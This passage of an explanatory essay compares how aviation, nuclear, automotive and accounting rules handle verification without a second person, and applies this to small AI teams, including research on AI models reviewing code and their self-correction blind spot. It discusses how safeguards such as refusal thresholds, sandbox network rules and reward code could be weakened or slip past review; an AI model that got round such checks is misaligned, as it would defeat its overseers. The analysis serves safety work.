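By contrast, EASA told Air Greenland that the binding rule requires companies to capture errors, and that independent inspection is only one accepted way to do so. A company may propose another method that suits its conditions if it achieves the same objective. This could allow planned work by one person, but the company must devise the alternative and persuade its regulator to accept it. An AI team could make the same argument for automated tests or an AI reviewer. However, it usually has no regulator to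 persuade, so the team itself would decide whether its alternative achieves the objective.

APT AvConsult, a consultancy, raised the opposite objection. It feared that some companies would treat commercial convenience as an unforeseen circumstance, especially when an aircraft needed repairs away from its base. It proposed letting engineers reinspect their own work on items such as oil filler caps, but always requiring two people for work such as replacing a flight-control component. EASA rejected the proposal, replying that a company must describe in its manual when and how it will use reinspection, and that the aviation authority must approve the description. APT AvConsult gave no figures on misuse, and EASA's reply gave none on how well reinspection works.

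GE Aviation questioned whether reinspection could find the most important errors. An engineer who has misread an instruction may make the same mistake on several engines, and will pass the work each time because it matches what they intended. EASA did not dispute this and again referred to alternative methods.

GE suggested checking that the work corresponds exactly to the written instruction, which could make reinspection more useful. If the manager who fitted the wrong windscreen bolts had compared the part numbers and torque setting with the documents after finishing, he might well have noticed that both were wrong. The comparison would help less if someone misread the instruction the same way twice, or if the instruction itself was wrong.

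### Supervisors as verifiers of nuclear designs

In the 1970s, the American nuclear regulator had to decide a related question, whether an engineer's supervisor could verify the engineer's design. A supervisor is a second person, but may have shaped the design and may want it finished.

The NRC's *Quality Assurance Requirements for the Design of Nuclear Power Plants* (1976) replaced a sentence on this subject in an industry standard. The new wording says the required verification should not be done by the designer's immediate supervisor or by anyone, whatever their job title, who prescribed a single design approach, ruled out certain design considerations or established the inputs for that part of the design. In a small AI company, this would often exclude the founder. A founder who told the engineer to use a particular penalty in the reward code, and who supplied the figures behind it, would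 be checking the code against their own assumptions.

The NRC still encouraged supervisors to check their subordinates' designs, but it did not count those checks as independent verification. If a designer, their supervisor and a third person all checked a design, only the third person's check would satisfy the requirement. The NRC also said that independent verification should not dilute a supervisor's responsibility for the work.

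By 2015 the regulator allowed an exception. The NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Description* (2015) is part of the plan that its staff use to review applications to build and operate nuclear plants. Applicants need not follow the plan, but they must explain any differences and show that their alternative is acceptable. The verifier should normally be neither the designer nor the designer's immediate supervisor. In exceptional circumstances the supervisor may verify the design if three conditions hold:

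1. The supervisor is the only technically qualified person.
2. The supervisor's own management approves the need in advance, and someone documents it for that individual case.
3. Quality audits examine how often the company uses supervisors as verifiers and how effective they are, in order to guard against abuse.

Even then, the designer may not verify the design. The exception reduces independence from the designer's chain of command but still requires a second qualified person. It does not expressly exclude a supervisor who chose the design approach or set the inputs. Such involvement was a separate problem under the 1976 guide, and the supervisor could share the designer's misunderstanding.

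The NRC treats inspection more strictly. Inspectors compare work such as maintenance or a modification with its instructions and drawings, and they must be qualified people who did not do the work. The plan's inspection criteria contain no exception for supervisors or staff shortages, so they don't provide for the kind of reinspection that a lone aircraft engineer does on a flight control.

The conditions for supervisors are hard to meet in a very small company. In a team of three, a technical lead could check an engineer's work, but there may be no manager above the lead to approve this. If the lead wrote the change, the supervisor exception does not help.

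### Unverified designs and irreversible steps

Nuclear companies can also defer verifying a design, under several conditions, when they cannot do it at the usual time. The NRC normally expects them to verify a design before they release it for purchasing, manufacturing or construction, or to another organisation to use in its own designs. Tests on a prototype or the first production unit may come later.

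It must document why the delay is justified. It must also identify and control the unverified part of the design and every other design document based on it. For example, if engineers have calculated the load on a pipe support but nobody has verified the calculation, they would mark the drawing of the support as unverified, along with the drawing of any wall whose strength depends on that load. Otherwise someone could later correct the calculation without updating the wall's design, leaving the wall too weak.

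Construction should not continue past the point where the installation becomes irreversible, which the NRC defines as the point after which removing it would require extensive demolition and rework. Workers might bolt the pipe support in place, since they could unbolt it, but should not bury it in concrete. The definition depends on how much work it would take to undo the installation, not on whether undoing it is physically possible. An AI team that kept an earlier copy of its model would still be bound by the limit if returning to that copy would waste weeks of training.

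The final deadline for verification is before anyone loads the fuel in a new plant, or before anyone relies on the component to do its job in an operating plant. The second deadline is easier to apply in other fields because it depends on use. The Monday check in the opening example could meet it if, until then, no one outside the team uses the model and the team does not rely on its safeguards. The team would still need to label the model and any results from it as dependent on an unverified edit.

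Deferring verification suits a team whose reviewer is away for the weekend, but it does not help a solo developer with no reviewer, who would reach the deadline with the change still unverified and have to withdraw it.

### How the exceptions compare

| | Aircraft reinspection under Part-145 | Nuclear verification by a supervisor | Deferred nuclear verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The author | The designer's immediate supervisor | An independent verifier, later than usual |
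| What justifies it | The assigned inspector is unexpectedly unavailable | Nobody else is technically qualified | The company cannot verify the design before releasing it |
| Who approves it | The regulator approves the company's procedure | The supervisor's management approves each case in advance | The plan names no one |
| What record it needs | An entry on the work card | A written case for the individual exception | A written justification and labels on all affected documents |
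| What limits apply afterwards | No later independent inspection is required | Audits of frequency and effectiveness | No irreversible steps and no reliance on the component |

In all three cases, someone competent still performs a full check, the organisation keeps a record, and necessity, not convenience, justifies the departure. A team that skips the check because it is busy does not meet these conditions, even if it records the omission.

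Among the exceptions, reinspection by the author removes the second person, verification by a supervisor gives up some independence from the author's chain of command, and deferral delays the check. Losing the second person is probably the most serious, because a supervisor or a late verifier can still notice a misunderstanding that the author cannot see. Reinspection also offers no protection against an author who means harm.

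It is therefore surprising that reinspection has the weakest limits afterwards. Once the engineer has signed the certificate, the aircraft can fly without a later check by anyone else. The American rule for remote helicopters, by contrast, requires inspections after every flight until another mechanic has checked the repair. The European approach relies more on conditions that must be met beforehand, especially the requirement to have assigned an inspector.

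All three exceptions were also written for organisations that have, or can reach, more than one competent person, rather than for a team of one.

### Whether exceptions become routine

Opponents of exceptions can argue that people will stretch them, as the hurried windscreen job suggests. In its comments to EASA, Aircraft Engineers International quoted a warning from the UK's accident investigators after another maintenance error. The investigators thought it unrealistic to assume that staff will always follow procedures, and wrote that relying on this could gradually shift normal practice away from best practice as people respond to pressure and to their colleagues. Their warning was about procedures in general, so it is a reason to expect that some engineers will misuse reinspection, but it doesn't show how many do.

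How much this matters depends on how often a team uses the exception. In the invented example from earlier, 5 faults a year survive the authors' rechecks, and a second person reduces these to 2. Suppose that a share *r* of the changes goes through reinspection alone, and that reinspection finds nothing the ordinary recheck missed. The number of faults left is then:

faults left = 2(1 − *r*) + 5*r* = 2 + 3*r*

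If the team uses the exception for 3 changes in 100, about 2.1 faults remain, hardly more than before. With 30 exceptions, 2.9 remain, and if every change is an exception, all 5 do. The formula assumes that exceptional changes are no more likely to be faulty than the rest. But people often make them late, tired and in a hurry, so even rare exceptions may leave more faults than calculated here.

The test for unforeseen shortages should keep the share low if someone applies it honestly, because a shortage that keeps recurring is no longer unforeseen. The NRC adds an outside check by having auditors count the exceptions. The count is useful because a team might have a good explanation for each of 30 reinspections in a year, but auditors could see from the total that its reviewer was not really available.

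Banning exceptions would not remove the pressure to avoid checks. European maintenance companies decide for themselves which tasks are critical, and the French authority warned EASA that if inspectors needed a full engineer's licence, companies would quietly keep the list of critical tasks as short as possible. Tasks left off the list would receive no independent inspection or reinspection, and no one would record an exception. The Swiss association said that in several incidents at large organisations, suitable rules were already in force but staff had not followed them. A strict rule can therefore appear to work because people have moved work outside it or ignored it.

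An exception leaves a record, but someone other than the person who made the change has to read it. At an approved aircraft maintenance company, the regulator can do this, and at a nuclear company, auditors and senior managers can. A three-person AI company may have only the colleague who was ill when the change was made. After returning, that colleague could ask why the change could not wait and then check it, although the aviation rule does not require this later check.

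## The view that independence should rise with the possible harm

A colleague who returns from sick leave to 30 self-approved changes cannot study them all closely. Supporters of grading would have the colleague review only the few that could do serious damage. They would routinely let authors verify their own low-harm changes, whereas European and UK aviation rules let people reinspect their own critical work only when a planned inspector is unexpectedly unavailable.

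### Where a second check is worth most

The invented figures from earlier show why reviewers' time should not go equally to every change. One change in ten contains a fault, the author's recheck misses half of the faults, and a second person misses 40% of those. The average benefit of sending a change to the second person is then:

harm prevented = 0.10 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.40) × harm if the fault survives = 0.03 × harm if the fault survives

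Suppose a surviving fault in a help page does 1 unit of harm and one in a sandbox's network rules does 10,000. Reviewing an edit to the help page prevents 0.03 units of harm on average, and reviewing an edit to the network rules prevents 300. Even if every edit to the help page contained a fault, reviewing one would prevent only 0.3 units.

Grading independence by possible harm may also improve the independent reviews that remain. A colleague with two hours a week for 20 changes can give each one six minutes. If the authors verify 16 of the changes themselves, the colleague can spend half an hour on each of the other four. The extra time helps only if the colleague uses it to work through the change.

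### Levels in airborne software

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, a standard published by the American body RTCA, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has objectives, which are results the developer must demonstrate, and the developer must achieve some of them "with independence".

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
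|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew struggling to fly safely | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience or a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, gives the same totals but counts 33, 21, 8 and 5 objectives with independence at Levels A to D. Each of these counts is three higher, possibly because they include the three objectives on dealing with the certification authority, which apply at all four levels.

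The levels also differ in what must be checked independently. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, lists 13 verification objectives that need independence at Level B and above. They include showing that the requirements are accurate, that the source code complies with them, and that the tests have exercised every statement in the code. The five objectives that need independence at Level C and the two at Level D concern quality assurance, which checks whether the team followed its own plans and standards. At those levels, developers may verify their own code, even though a Level C failure could noticeably reduce an aircraft's safety margin.

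DO-178C is therefore a strong precedent for letting developers routinely verify their own work, but even at Level D, someone independent confirms that the team did the checks it had planned. Level A, the strictest level, has only two more objectives than Level B but requires independence for twelve more.

A small team could meet the definition of independence. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from LDRA, another tool vendor, summarises RTCA's supporting guidance. Under that guidance, the verifier must be someone other than the developer, or in some cases a tool, but need not work for a different company or report to a different manager. The person who writes the source code should not also write the tests of its detailed requirements, but may write tests of the broader ones.

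The guidance is stricter about parameter data, which are settings that change the software's behaviour without changing its code. One person creates the file, another verifies it, and a third, independent person confirms that the verification was done properly. A refusal threshold stored in a settings file is closely equivalent to parameter data, and checking it this way would involve all three members of the team in the opening example.

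EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* requires applicants who use the standard to satisfy all the objectives for the level assigned to their software. A small developer must therefore meet the same objectives as a large one whose software has the same level, and how much independence it needs depends on the possible harm.

DO-178C offers less support for these particular thresholds. Holloway and Graydon report that the committee behind the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on the reasons for them and least on the reasons for assigning them to particular levels. The assignments reflect what experienced engineers could accept rather than measurements of how many faults an independent verifier catches.

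### Independent assessors for factories and cars

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant, has a table of minimum levels of independence for people carrying out "functional safety assessment", which is a different activity from verification. An assessor judges whether the whole system is safe enough, using evidence that includes the results of verification.

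The assessor's independence rises with the safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 on which 4 demands the most dependable protection. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the table from the standard's 2010 edition, which works as follows:

| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person or department, depending on the circumstances |
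| SIL 3 | An independent department or organisation, depending on the circumstances |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

Where the table offers a choice, the more independent option applies if the design is complex or novel, or if the team has little experience with similar designs. Most AI systems would therefore need the more independent option. A team of three has no second department, and according to a note in the standard, quoted by the automation company Omron, some companies may have to look outside the company even for an independent person. A large company, by contrast, may be able to supply an "independent organisation" from its own staff if that group has separate management and resources.

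ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, also grades checks on the safety work as a whole. 42how, an automotive website, explains that its confirmation measures consist of confirmation reviews, functional safety audits and functional safety assessments. The 2018 edition gives them four levels of independence:

| Level | Who carries out the measure | Could a colleague in a three-person team do it? |
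|---|---|---|
| I0 | The measure is advisable but optional, and anyone who does it must not have created the work | Yes |
| I1 | Someone who did not create the work | Yes |
| I2 | Someone outside the team that created it, with a different immediate superior | Rarely |
| I3 | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product | No |

The level of independence required depends on the measure and on the hazard, which the standard rates from A to D. For a functional safety assessment, there is no requirement at A, and the level is I0 at B, I2 at C and I3 at D. At I0, a company can choose whether to do the assessment, but if it does, the assessor must be someone other than the person whose work is being assessed.

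The IEC and ISO scales grade the independence of assessors, so neither SIL 1 nor I0 is a basis for letting engineers verify their own code changes. Of these standards, only DO-178C directly grades the independence of verification, so it is the best guide for individual changes. The IEC and ISO scales are more useful for deciding who should judge whether a small team's whole system is ready for release.

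### Rules that make allowances for small organisations

Accountants faced this staffing problem long before AI developers did. Segregation of duties means that no single employee should be able to approve a payment, make it and record it, since that person could steal money or hide a mistake. A small company may have one bookkeeper who does all three. Auditing Standard 2201, which governs audits of internal control at US public companies, recognises that smaller companies may use alternative controls when they have too few staff to separate duties, and directs the auditor to evaluate whether they are effective.

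Compensating controls still involve a second person, but that person checks later and looks at less. For example, a manager might read a list of every payment each month, compare a few with their invoices, or check the bank reconciliation. These controls suit errors that leave a trace and can be corrected, such as a duplicate payment. An AI team could treat changes to its help pages the same way and have a founder read the week's edits on Friday. A Friday review would be a poor control for a network rule that lets a model reach outside machines on Tuesday, because the model could use that access before anyone checked the rule.

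The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to have a quality management system, a documented set of procedures that covers design verification among other things. The version passed in 2024 lets a microenterprise follow a simplified system if it has no partner or linked companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 63*. Under EU rules, a microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million, so a team of ten does not qualify.

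Under the 2024 text reproduced by Springlex, the simplification must not affect the level of protection, and microenterprises remain subject to the Act's other duties, including those on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. A three-person company could write a much shorter procedure than a large one, but it could not use its size as a reason to leave a dangerous change unchecked.

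The EU has since amended the Act through its Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The Commission's original proposal, described in Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, also extended simplified quality management to all small and medium-sized companies. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* says it also offered adapted systems to "small mid-caps", companies with up to 749 employees. A company of that size can easily find a second engineer, so the proposal addresses the cost of compliance more than a shortage of reviewers.

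The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) addresses the lack of an outside evaluator. Its safety chapter is voluntary and covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which few small teams train. Providers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Smaller providers may ask the Commission's AI Office for help.

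A provider may proceed without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and still finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. A small team could apply this principle to individual changes. If nobody is available to review a new refusal threshold, the team could choose a more cautious value than it would have with a reviewer's agreement, or release the change to fewer users. This is harder for a change with no intermediate settings, such as opening a network connection.

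### Three changes graded

Suppose the three-person team has three changes waiting. One corrects a sentence on a help page. Another raises the refusal classifier's blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, because users have complained about refusals of harmless requests. The third adds a rule to the sandbox's network settings that lets a model under test download software packages from one website.

The team could grade each change by severity (the worst harm a fault could plausibly cause), reach (how many people or machines it could affect before someone notices) and reversibility (whether anyone can undo the harm). Reversibility has to refer to the harm rather than the edit, because a team can undo almost any edit in seconds.

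| Change | Severity | Reach | Reversibility | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-page wording | A user is confused | Every visitor | Complete | The author |
| Refusal threshold | Someone gets help with a serious crime | Every user | The team can restore the setting but cannot recall the answers | A competent colleague, before full release |
| Sandbox network access | The model damages or breaks into outside machines | Whatever the connection can reach | The team can close the connection but perhaps not repair the damage | Someone who neither designed the sandbox nor asked for the access, preferably from outside the team, before any model runs |

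Teams can turn such a table into a score by multiplying the probability of a problem by the size of the loss. *Build Software Safely!* (Feo Flushing, 2025), a university course on software engineering, teaches this common method but warns that risk analysis often becomes a "numbers game" for justifying decisions.

Suppose the team rates the three changes from 1 to 5 for severity, reach and irreversibility. It gives the help page 1, 5 and 1, the threshold 4, 5 and 3, and the sandbox 5, 2 and 5. The sandbox's reach is low because only one test is planned. Multiplying the ratings gives the threshold 60 points and the sandbox 50, while adding them gives each 12. An engineer who wanted the sandbox change approved quickly could choose multiplication because it ranks that change below the threshold.

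A safer rule is to let severity set the minimum class and use reach and irreversibility only to raise it. The help page then stays in the lowest class even though every visitor sees it, because a fault there would do almost no harm. The sandbox change stays in the highest class even if the test is short.

Releasing the new threshold to fewer users would reduce the number of dangerous requests it lets through. Suppose the service receives 100,000 requests a day, and one in 5,000 is dangerous and scores between 0.5 and 0.6. The new threshold would let through 20 dangerous requests a day, or about 50 between Friday evening and Monday morning. If only one user in a hundred gets the new threshold, the expected number over that period falls to half a request. This could justify releasing the change on Friday and having a colleague check it on Monday, but the check is still necessary because each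 dangerous answer would be as harmful as before.

The grade should not depend on what the author expects the change to do. An engineer who has misread whether a high score means danger or safety might describe a new threshold as stricter and therefore harmless. Any change to the threshold should get the same grade, whether it raises or lowers the number.

The wording fix was easy to grade because the model never reads the help page. In the system prompt, the same correction could alter how the model interprets the next instruction, so it would belong in the same class as the threshold change. NASA's *SWE-134*, a handbook entry on safety-critical software, tells assurance staff to confirm that a design isolates safety-critical parts and data from the rest. With that isolation, a team can reasonably treat a change outside those parts as minor. A system prompt has no such isolation, since the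 model reads all of it together, so a team cannot safely treat changes to any of its sentences as minor.

### When the author does the grading

The main weakness of grading changes by possible harm is that, in a small team, the engineer who makes a change usually also decides how dangerous it is. An engineer who does not realise that the monitor depends on a logging library will call an edit to that library minor, and nobody else will review it.

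In aviation, a separate safety assessment sets the software's level before anyone applies DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon warn that if this assessment assigns Level D to software that belongs at Level A, developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them. They also say that DO-178C alone would work poorly in a field where developers commonly write their own requirements. Many small AI teams write their own requirements.

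To estimate roughly how much underrating matters, suppose that 20 of the team's 100 yearly changes could do serious harm. At the earlier rates, 2 of the 20 contain a fault, the authors' rechecks miss 1, and a second person would reduce this to 0.4. If authors wrongly grade a random quarter of the 20 as minor, 0.55 faults remain instead of 0.4, which is a modest loss.

But authors are more likely to underrate the changes they get wrong, because someone who misunderstands a safeguard is more likely both to make a mistake in it and to think that the change cannot affect it. In the worst case, every fault the authors miss is in a change they have underrated. One fault then remains, the same as if the team had no second reviewer, even though its records would show that a colleague had checked 15 of the 20 dangerous changes.

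Supporters of grading reply that a team can list the files and settings in each class before anyone has a deadline to meet. Any change to a listed item would then take that item's class, however small it looked, so a one-character edit to the reward code would go to a colleague for review without any discussion of whether it was important. NASA comes close to this when it asks assurance staff to take part in peer reviews of all software changes affecting safety-critical software.

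This moves the judgement to the list, so the list itself needs an independent check. ISO 26262 similarly requires, for cars, that the analysis rating the hazards be reviewed at I3, its highest level of independence, even when the analysis concludes that no special safety measures are needed. A small team probably cannot match I3, but it may be able to pay an outsider to review the list once, even if it could not pay for a review of every change. Anyone can be allowed to add a file to a high class, but removing one should need a second person's agreement.

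Fixed classes can still be wrong, and the error then repeats every time the class is used. The British classification put fitting the One-Eleven's windscreen in too low a class, so the manager who did the job did not need to have it inspected. Companies may also keep the list short to save work, as the French aviation authority warned EASA. A team can reduce these risks by putting any unlisted change in a high class until someone has considered it.

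Checking a sample of the changes classed as minor would reveal some of the remaining errors, but a small sample is weak evidence. If 5 of 80 such changes are dangerous, a colleague who picks 8 at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one. Choosing changes that affect something a safeguard depends on would work better, but the colleague would need to know the system well enough to recognise them.

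Grading also gives up some protection against deliberate harm. If authors can release low-class changes alone, a dishonest author will look for a low-class file that can affect a safeguard. Fixed classes prevent the author from relabelling the reward code as minor, but they cannot stop an attack through a file that everyone wrongly thought was harmless.

For a solo developer, grading reduces the number of outside reviews to arrange. With the invented figures, an outsider would have to review 20 changes a year instead of 100, which might make paying for the reviews affordable. The developer would still need an outsider to verify each of those 20.

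## The view that tools and AI reviewers can replace a second person

A solo developer who grades changes carefully may still need an outsider for 20 reviews a year. A more permissive view is that software could do many of those reviews, because a check is valuable only for the faults it finds, and a tool may find more than a tired colleague. Supporters can point to the standard for aircraft software, which already lets a tool take the place of a person.

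### What aviation requires of a tool

DO-178C calls for a verifier other than the developer, then adds that "A tool may be used to achieve equivalence to the human verification activity." The quotation is from the English wording in *RTCA DO-178C 机载系统和设备认证中的软件注意事项*, a Chinese blog post that reproduces the text, and LDRA, the tool vendor, paraphrases it the same way. The permission depends on equivalence, and a separate section of the standard covers how to show it.

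Under that section, which Holloway and Graydon quote in their report for the FAA, a tool must provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces. The procedure for showing this is called tool qualification. A company must qualify a tool only when nobody verifies its output, and the qualification covers the tool's use in one particular aircraft system. According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, the committee behind the standard wanted to encourage the use of tools because they are potentially more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis.

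How much evidence a tool needs depends on the harm it could do. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* lists the tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-5, the least demanding, to TQL-1, the most demanding.

| What the tool does | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
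| Makes checks that justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An AI coding agent would belong in the row for tools that produce part of the software. An AI reviewer would belong in the last row, or in the middle one if the team cited its approval as a reason to skip other checks. The requirements are lighter for the reviewer because it can only miss a fault, whereas the agent can introduce one.

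Even TQL-5 is demanding by the standards of a small AI company. The FAA report lists what the developer must show:

- The tool's users have written down what it must do, in enough detail to test.
- The installed tool does what they wrote down and meets the needs of the project.
- Every version has a clear label, and the team uses only authorised versions.
- Someone independent has reviewed whether the team followed its plans.
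- The team has considered whether any known problems stop the tool from doing its job.

A qualified tool therefore saves a second person's time on every change, but the team still needs an independent person to review how it qualified the tool. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, the tool's developers should also not write the test cases for the installed tool, according to *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), an unofficial clarification by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a group of the standards' users.

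A team could try to qualify an AI reviewer in a similar way. It might require the reviewer to report any edit that makes a harmful answer score higher, plant 20 such edits and count how many the reviewer finds. Finding all 20 would be encouraging, but a reviewer that misses 14% of such edits would still do so about one time in 20. The result would apply only to the tested version, and the company that runs a model may replace it without changing its name. To show that the reviewer is equivalent to the person it would replace, the team would also need that person's detection rate, which few small teams have.

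Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* considers whether two unqualified tools, developed separately to meet the same requirements, could replace one qualified tool. DO-330, the companion standard on tools, mentions this as a possible alternative but does not define how much it should count, so authorities may treat it differently. A team that asks two AI models to review the same change has the same problem in deciding how much the two reviews should count.

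These are not legal requirements even in aviation. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C and DO-330 as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the agency's rules.

### What tests, static analysis and proofs can establish

Suppose that every answer in the three-person team's training data has a harm rating from 0 to 5. The engineer assumes that 5 means most harmful, but the people who rated the answers used 5 for harmless. The engineer writes this reward rule:

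score = quality − 2 × harm rating

A harmless answer with a quality of 8 and a rating of 5 now scores −2. A dangerous answer of the same quality, with a rating of 0, scores 8. The model will learn to prefer the dangerous one. The engineer then runs three automated checks.

| Method | What it does | What it can establish | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Runs the code on chosen inputs | The code gives the expected result for those inputs | Passes, because the engineer expects −2 for a rating of 5 |
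| Static analysis | Examines the code without running it | The code is free of certain recognisable faults, such as a misspelt variable | Passes, because the formula is valid code |
| Formal proof | Derives a stated property of the code mathematically | The property holds for every input the proof covers | Succeeds in showing that a higher rating never raises the score |

The proof gives the strongest guarantee of the three checks, but it guarantees the wrong thing because, like the other two, it depends on the engineer's belief about the scale. According to LDRA, the purpose of independence in DO-178C is to stop one misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification.

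The same checks are much better at finding slips. If the engineer had typed a plus sign instead of the minus, the code would have returned 18 instead of −2 and the test would have failed. But slips are the faults authors find most easily when they reread their work, so most of the faults that survive this recheck are misunderstandings. A test suite written by the author may therefore find many faults overall and still have a high conditional miss rate.

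The result changes if someone else decides what the test should expect, and it makes little difference who runs it. For example, a colleague who had read the raters' instructions might have written a test months earlier that required an answer with bomb-making instructions to score lower than a refusal. The engineer's new rule would fail that test immediately, even if the colleague were unavailable.

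But the colleague needs a reliable source for the expectation. The Chinese translation in the blog post reverses DO-178C's rule about who tests the detailed requirements, so that the coder and the test writer should be the same person. Two developers who both relied on that translation could check each other's work and agree on the wrong rule.

Software teams often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but coverage is a poor measure of how well a trained model has been tested. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites a finding that one randomly chosen input achieved 100% coverage of a machine-learning program. A neural network typically performs the same operations on every input, and its behaviour depends mostly on the numbers it learned. Tests could therefore run all of a refusal classifier's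 code and show almost nothing about which requests it refuses.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls for at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, by test or formal proof, and for this work to be sufficiently independent of development. It also calls for a log of how the team kept the verification data from the developers. A lone developer cannot hide data from themselves, but an outsider could prepare the examples once, keep them from the developer and test each new version on them.

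An AI reviewer might catch errors that the automated checks miss. It could read the raters' instructions alongside the code and find that the two use the scale in opposite directions, even if nobody had thought to write a test for that. The case for replacing the second person depends on how often an AI reviewer would catch such errors.

### Errors in a model's own reply

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether language models correct an error less often when it appears in their own reply than when it appears in a user's message. In one condition, the user's message contained both the question and a wrong answer. In the other, Tsui put the same wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. Everything else was identical, so a model that corrected the error only in the user's message must have had the knowledge to correct it in its own reply too.

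The errors came from three sets of problems. The 286 easiest used trivial questions with simple mistakes, such as an answer that was off by one. Another 1,313 were school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted faulty reasoning, and 448 contained genuine errors from solutions written by language models. Tsui then calculated:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

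"Corrected" means the model reached the right final answer. Across 14 open models not specially trained in step-by-step reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in a user's message would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply.

The closed models did better, but their blind spots were still substantial, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The average on logic and object-tracking tasks was 62.8%.

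Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would bring it from 64.5% down to about 7%. Further training on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui attributes the problem mainly to training data. The typical example in ordinary datasets contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets produced by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

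*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a different explanation. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that as a model writes, it carries its own error forward in its internal state, which makes the wrong continuation look more likely, whereas an error from outside arrives as text, which the model can judge against a context that the error has not affected. This may be relevant to errors that a model makes itself, but it fits Tsui's main experiment poorly, because Tsui inserted the errors as text in both conditions and changed only the marker showing whose turn it was.

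The 64.5% figure matters less than it seems for a team choosing a reviewer, because newer models with more training in reasoning probably have a smaller blind spot. An engineer who asks for a review also starts a new turn, so the model does not just continue its faulty reply. A smaller test by Tsui is more relevant. It used mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them again as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

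The models therefore missed 89% to 96% of their own surviving errors even when the errors no longer appeared to be theirs. If an AI reviewer did as badly on the five faults left after the author's recheck in the earlier invented example, 4.5 to 4.8 would remain on average. The comparison is loose, because the errors concerned mathematics and facts, and the experiment did not test models as dedicated code reviewers. But the experiment shows that hiding where an error came from does little to help a model that lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

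### Reviewing in a fresh session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested a procedure any small team could copy. One session with a model produces the work. A new session then receives only the finished work and a standard request to check it for errors, contradictions and omissions. Song expected the new session to do better because the instructions and reasoning behind the work would not influence its review.

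Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each, 150 in all, and had the same model review every piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. The F1 score in the table combines the two columns before it and is high only if both are high.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
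|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original request | The request and the finished work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session. It also beat a single review in the original session, but a lead that large would arise by chance about 26% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The single review found slightly more of the planted errors but also raised more false alarms.

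The paper's second version makes weaker claims than the first. Song excluded one of the three runs of the single review because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. With that run included, the fresh session's lead over every alternative would have been statistically significant. Song also corrected the claim that the fresh session had come first in all three runs, when it had come first in only one.

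The fresh session seemed most useful for the errors that Song had classed as critical, which is where a small team would want it. It found 40% of them, compared with 32% for the single review, but Song did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

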